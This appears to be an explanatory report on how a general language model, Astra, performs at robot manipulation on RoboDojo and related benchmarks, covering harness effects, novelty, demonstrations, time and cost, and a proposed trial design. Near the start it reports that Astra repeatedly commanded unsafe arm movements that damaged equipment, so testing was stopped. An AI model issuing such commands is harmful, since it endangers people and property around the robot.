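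Zhang and colleagues stopped Astra's first physical tests on RoboDojo tasks after the model repeatedly commanded unsafe movements, some of which damaged equipment, though nobody was hurt. In the 33 trials they kept, across 12 tasks, Astra had one full success, at stacking bowls, and a progress score of 7%. The sample is small and selected, but the result is a reason not to infer safe physical control from first place in a simulator. By then OpenWAM-α, a trained policy, had reached a 24.4% success rate and a 37.6% progress score on the full set of 18 physical tasks. Its success rate was nearly double π0.5's in July.

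Astra did better in other tests. Understanding Robots' *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* reports that on one physical task, putting a block in a bowl, the success rate was 95% with Astra, compared with 5% with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. Robocurve ran the evaluation. Its backer, Y Combinator, describes it as a public benefit corporation that builds open-source tools for testing robots.

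Robocurve's October comparison of nine language models used six of RoboDojo's physical tasks on a different pair of arms. Its harness limited how far an arm could move in one action to prevent sudden swings. The best model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored 48.4% on progress, less than a point ahead of Claude Opus 5.5.

That 48.4% is not directly comparable with π0.5's 22.9% from July. The six tasks are easier than the other 12, at least for π0.5, which averaged 39% progress and 25% success on what appear to be the same six, but only 15% and 7% on the rest. Three human judges score RoboDojo's official trials, while in Leet and colleagues' test GPT-6 Astra graded the videos, including those of its own trials. Their test also gave a model credit for the furthest step it reached, even if it later undid the work.

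#### The harness comparison in November

In November, Robocurve reported that the newer GPT-6.2 Astra scored 97% on the six easiest physical tasks using Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and 66% using another harness. Scores in Robocurve's October paper measured average progress, so these figures may not be success rates.

The same model thus gained 31 points from a change of harness, much more than the differences between the leading models in October. This fits earlier results. Leet and colleagues cite a study by Jia and colleagues in which the older Astra could both command the arms directly and write and run programs. It succeeded at least 80% of the time in seven of eight task set-ups. A program can carry out a series of movements and check the result of each, so the model doesn't have to make a separate decision for every correction, as it does when it issues single commands.

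Robocurve then retired the benchmark. With one system at 97%, the tasks leave almost no room to measure further improvement. The scores could not have kept doubling every 54 days, since 48% can double only once without exceeding 100%.

Retiring a test is good practice when it no longer separates the best systems, but it does not mean that robots have mastered physical work, or even RoboDojo. The full physical set includes harder tasks, such as plugging in a charger, which none of the ten policies completed even once in July. A score on the six easiest tasks is very weak evidence of how a policy would perform on the harder ones.

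### What was new to each system

RoboDojo tests the trained policies at several levels of novelty. The standard scenes are close to the demonstrations, the randomised scenes change what the robot sees and which objects it handles, and the Open tasks change the instruction and recombine known skills. No group was designed to require an entirely new skill.

The Open scores are more informative in the September results, because general incompetence no longer explains them. DM0.5 completed 47% of trials on the Memory tasks but 2% on the Open ones, so it had some fairly reliable skills but could rarely apply them to new instructions. Between July and September, the highest average among trained policies rose from 8.8% to 19.3%, but their highest score on the Open tasks rose only from 1.7% to 4.4%. Most of the progress was on tasks for which developers had demonstrations.

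Astra received no demonstrations for any group, not just the Open one. Its success rate was 31.0% on the Open tasks and 30.5% on the Generalisation tasks, so the choice of which tasks to leave out of RoboDojo's training data apparently made no difference to Astra. Its 4% on Precision is therefore a sign of poor control or poor depth judgement rather than trouble with novelty.

Two reservations apply to Astra's results. Astra received a written description of each task and its scoring stages, taken from RoboDojo's documentation, while the trained policies got only the instruction. RoboDojo's tasks had also been public for two months when Astra came out, and Zhang and colleagues cannot rule out that it was trained on related material.

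#### Reversing the controls

Zhang and colleagues also tested whether Astra could cope when something was wrong with its cameras or controls. They chose eight scenes in which it had already picked up an object, and disturbed one thing at a time without explaining the change.

| Change | Successes out of 8 |
|---|---|
| None | 8 |
| Camera images upside down | 8 |
| Camera images mirrored | 6 |
| No overhead camera | 6 |
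| Only one wrist camera | 3 |
| Every movement lands about 10 cm off | 3 |
| Directions of movement reversed | 4 |

In one trial with reversed directions, Astra tried to move towards a pair of scissors but saw the edge of the table. It noted that it had confused forward and back, changed course, and eventually lifted the scissors. This is good evidence that it can correct a mistaken assumption during a task, an ability that few robot tests are designed to measure.

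How well Astra adapts is much less certain. Each condition had only eight trials, and the description of the controls listed the reversed limits, which may have revealed the change. Nobody tested a trained policy under the same disturbances, so how Astra compares with one is unknown.

### Experience before and during the tests

The trained policies had about 35 minutes of simulated demonstrations per practised task, in addition to pretraining that varied by developer. Astra had no such demonstrations, but its general training was very large and OpenAI has not released the model. RoboDojo therefore shows that Astra needs less task-specific experience to do some tasks at all, but it cannot show which kind of system learns more efficiently overall.

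If Astra learned as quickly as people do, one example should help it. Zhang and colleagues gave it a successful demonstration of the same task in a different layout and ran 340 trials on 34 tasks. They ran another 340 trials using a written account of the demonstration, and compared the results with Astra's earlier results on the same layouts.

| Help given | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 22.9% |
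| Demonstration as images and gripper positions | 17.9% |
| Demonstration described in text | 12.9% |

Astra did worse with the demonstrations. With images, 31 failures became successes and 48 successes became failures. A split at least that uneven would occur by chance about 7% of the time. With text, the counts were 18 and 52, which is too uneven to plausibly be chance. Astra may have copied positions from the example that were wrong for the new layout. Zhang and colleagues tried only one way of presenting a demonstration, so another way might help. By contrast, the robot model GEN-1.5 often succeeded at short tasks after a single demonstration.

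Practice helped Astra more in a separate simulation, where it wrote a program to play "Twinkle, Twinkle, Little Star" on a piano with two robot hands, read a list of the keys played and their times, and revised the program. After 33 attempts in 34 minutes, it scored 0.90 on a scale from 0 to 1 that penalizes wrong and missed notes. A controller trained by reinforcement learning scored 0.89. On a harder piece, part of a Chopin nocturne, Astra scored only 0.60 after 150 attempts.

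The finished program was fairly narrow. Without further changes, it scored 0.90 on a C major scale it had never played but 0.56 on a D major scale. Astra could learn a new piece with practice, but the program it produced transferred only to some other music. To see both results, an evaluator would have to let Astra practise a new piece and also test the finished program on music it had not practised.

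### The people behind the 76%

RoboDojo's human scores measure only how well highly practised operators can control these robots. The three operators in the simulated test each had more than 1,000 hours of experience with simulated teleoperation, about 48 times the length of the whole simulated training set. Those in the physical test had more than 1,500 hours each. Both groups had also helped make the training data.

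This makes them a poor reference for adaptability, though an excellent check that the tasks are feasible. They may have had an advantage on the Open tasks, which were new to the policies but not necessarily to people who had worked on the benchmark.

The expert operators succeeded only 64% of the time on Precision. People working with their own hands would presumably do much better. If a future policy exceeded 64%, its developer could truthfully claim that it had beaten human experts, but only experts working through the operators' interface.

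### Time and cost

RoboDojo's simulated success rates barely reflect how long Astra spends thinking, because its movements used up the simulator's step limit in proportion to their distance, while its pauses used none of it. Pauses do matter on a physical robot. Understanding Robots reports that Claude Opus 5 took seven minutes to put a block in a bowl covered with paper, which took a specialised model seven seconds.

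Leet and colleagues measured the time and cost of each completed step, such as putting one object into a safe, including the time and money spent on failures.

| Model and setting | Minutes per step | Cost per step |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, fastest service | 1.1 | $4.51 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, high reasoning | 1.7 | $1.22 |
| GPT-6 Astra, high reasoning | 1.9 | $1.67 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 4.2 | $0.38 |
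| Gemini 4 Argon | 8.5 | $0.97 |

Putting three objects in the safe and closing it counts as four steps. At these averages, the fastest version of Astra would take about four and a half minutes and cost about $18 to complete the task. Gemini 4 Argon, which had the highest progress score, would take more than half an hour, and its reasoning sometimes took so long that an arm overheated while holding its position.

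A better harness can reduce cost as well as time. In Robocurve's experiment with three bottles, the modified controls let Astra set the speed of its movements and send several commands at once. Laurente-Ticong reports that an attempt cost $164.34 on average with the original controls and $12.72 with the modified ones. Only half of the attempts with the original controls succeeded, so each success cost about $329, compared with about $13 with the modified controls.

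The modified controls also count toward the experience budget. Robocurve developed them with Codex. If part of that work was specific to bottles, the ten successes out of ten overstate how well the system would do with an unfamiliar object.

### How far the results extend

Astra has also done well on several benchmarks other than RoboDojo, but not on all of them. *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* (2026) reports a 57.1% success rate on RoboLab's simulated table-top tasks, about twice that of π0.5. With ten times the budget, Astra reached 69.2%. *Large Multimodal Models for Direct Robot Control* (2026) tested Astra on five benchmarks and reports strong results on several without any training on them, but results far behind those of trained policies on RoboCasa GR1.

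This makes it very unlikely that Astra's ability is specific to one benchmark, but that ability is still uneven. *Fewer Tokens, Better Action* (2026) reports that Astra had almost no success on RoboDojo tasks that need precision. A developer would most want to see improvement in the Precision group before calling the system general. Nobody has published a full run of GPT-6.2 Astra on all five groups, and its 97% on easy physical tasks is not a substitute for one.

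The strongest conclusion about adaptability is therefore that a general language model can do a minority of manipulation tasks, of varied kinds, that nobody demonstrated to it, and can sometimes correct itself when the controls don't work as expected. The trained policies on RoboDojo in 2026 mostly could not do tasks they had not been shown, however well they performed on practised ones. RoboDojo provides no evidence that either kind of system learns an unfamiliar manual skill as readily as an ordinary adult.

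#### A trial that would decide more

An evaluator could test this by running three systems on one of RoboDojo's physical robots: GPT-6.2 Astra through Codex, the best trained policy, and a combination of the two. The developers would freeze the models and harnesses on the same day. The evaluator would then devise 20 tasks, with as many requiring precision as reasoning, and include purpose-built objects such as a box with an unusual latch. An experienced teleoperator would confirm that the robot can do each task.

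Every system would attempt the tasks after zero, one and ten demonstrations, ten times in each case, and its computing time would count toward the time taken. Twenty adults who had never controlled a robot would get an hour to learn the controls and then attempt the same tasks by teleoperation. Separate groups of adults would see zero, one or ten demonstrations, and another 20 would work by hand.

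Each system would make 200 attempts at each level of demonstration. If each attempt took four minutes and cost about $13, as in the modified bottle experiment, each level would take Astra about 13 hours and cost about $2,500, not counting the time to reset the scenes. If success rates had a standard deviation of about 30 percentage points across tasks, the average over 20 tasks would have a standard error of about seven points, which is small enough to detect a large gap.

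If Astra scored 90% on the new tasks without demonstrations, close to the novices using the same robot, that would be strong evidence of general adaptability at table-top work. The comparison with bare hands would show how much the robot's body still limits its performance. If Astra's score fell to 30% and stayed there after ten demonstrations, the 97% would have depended on easy tasks or a well-tuned harness. A trained policy that started near zero but overtook Astra after ten demonstrations would be better at learning new skills, though worse at tasks it had not been shown.
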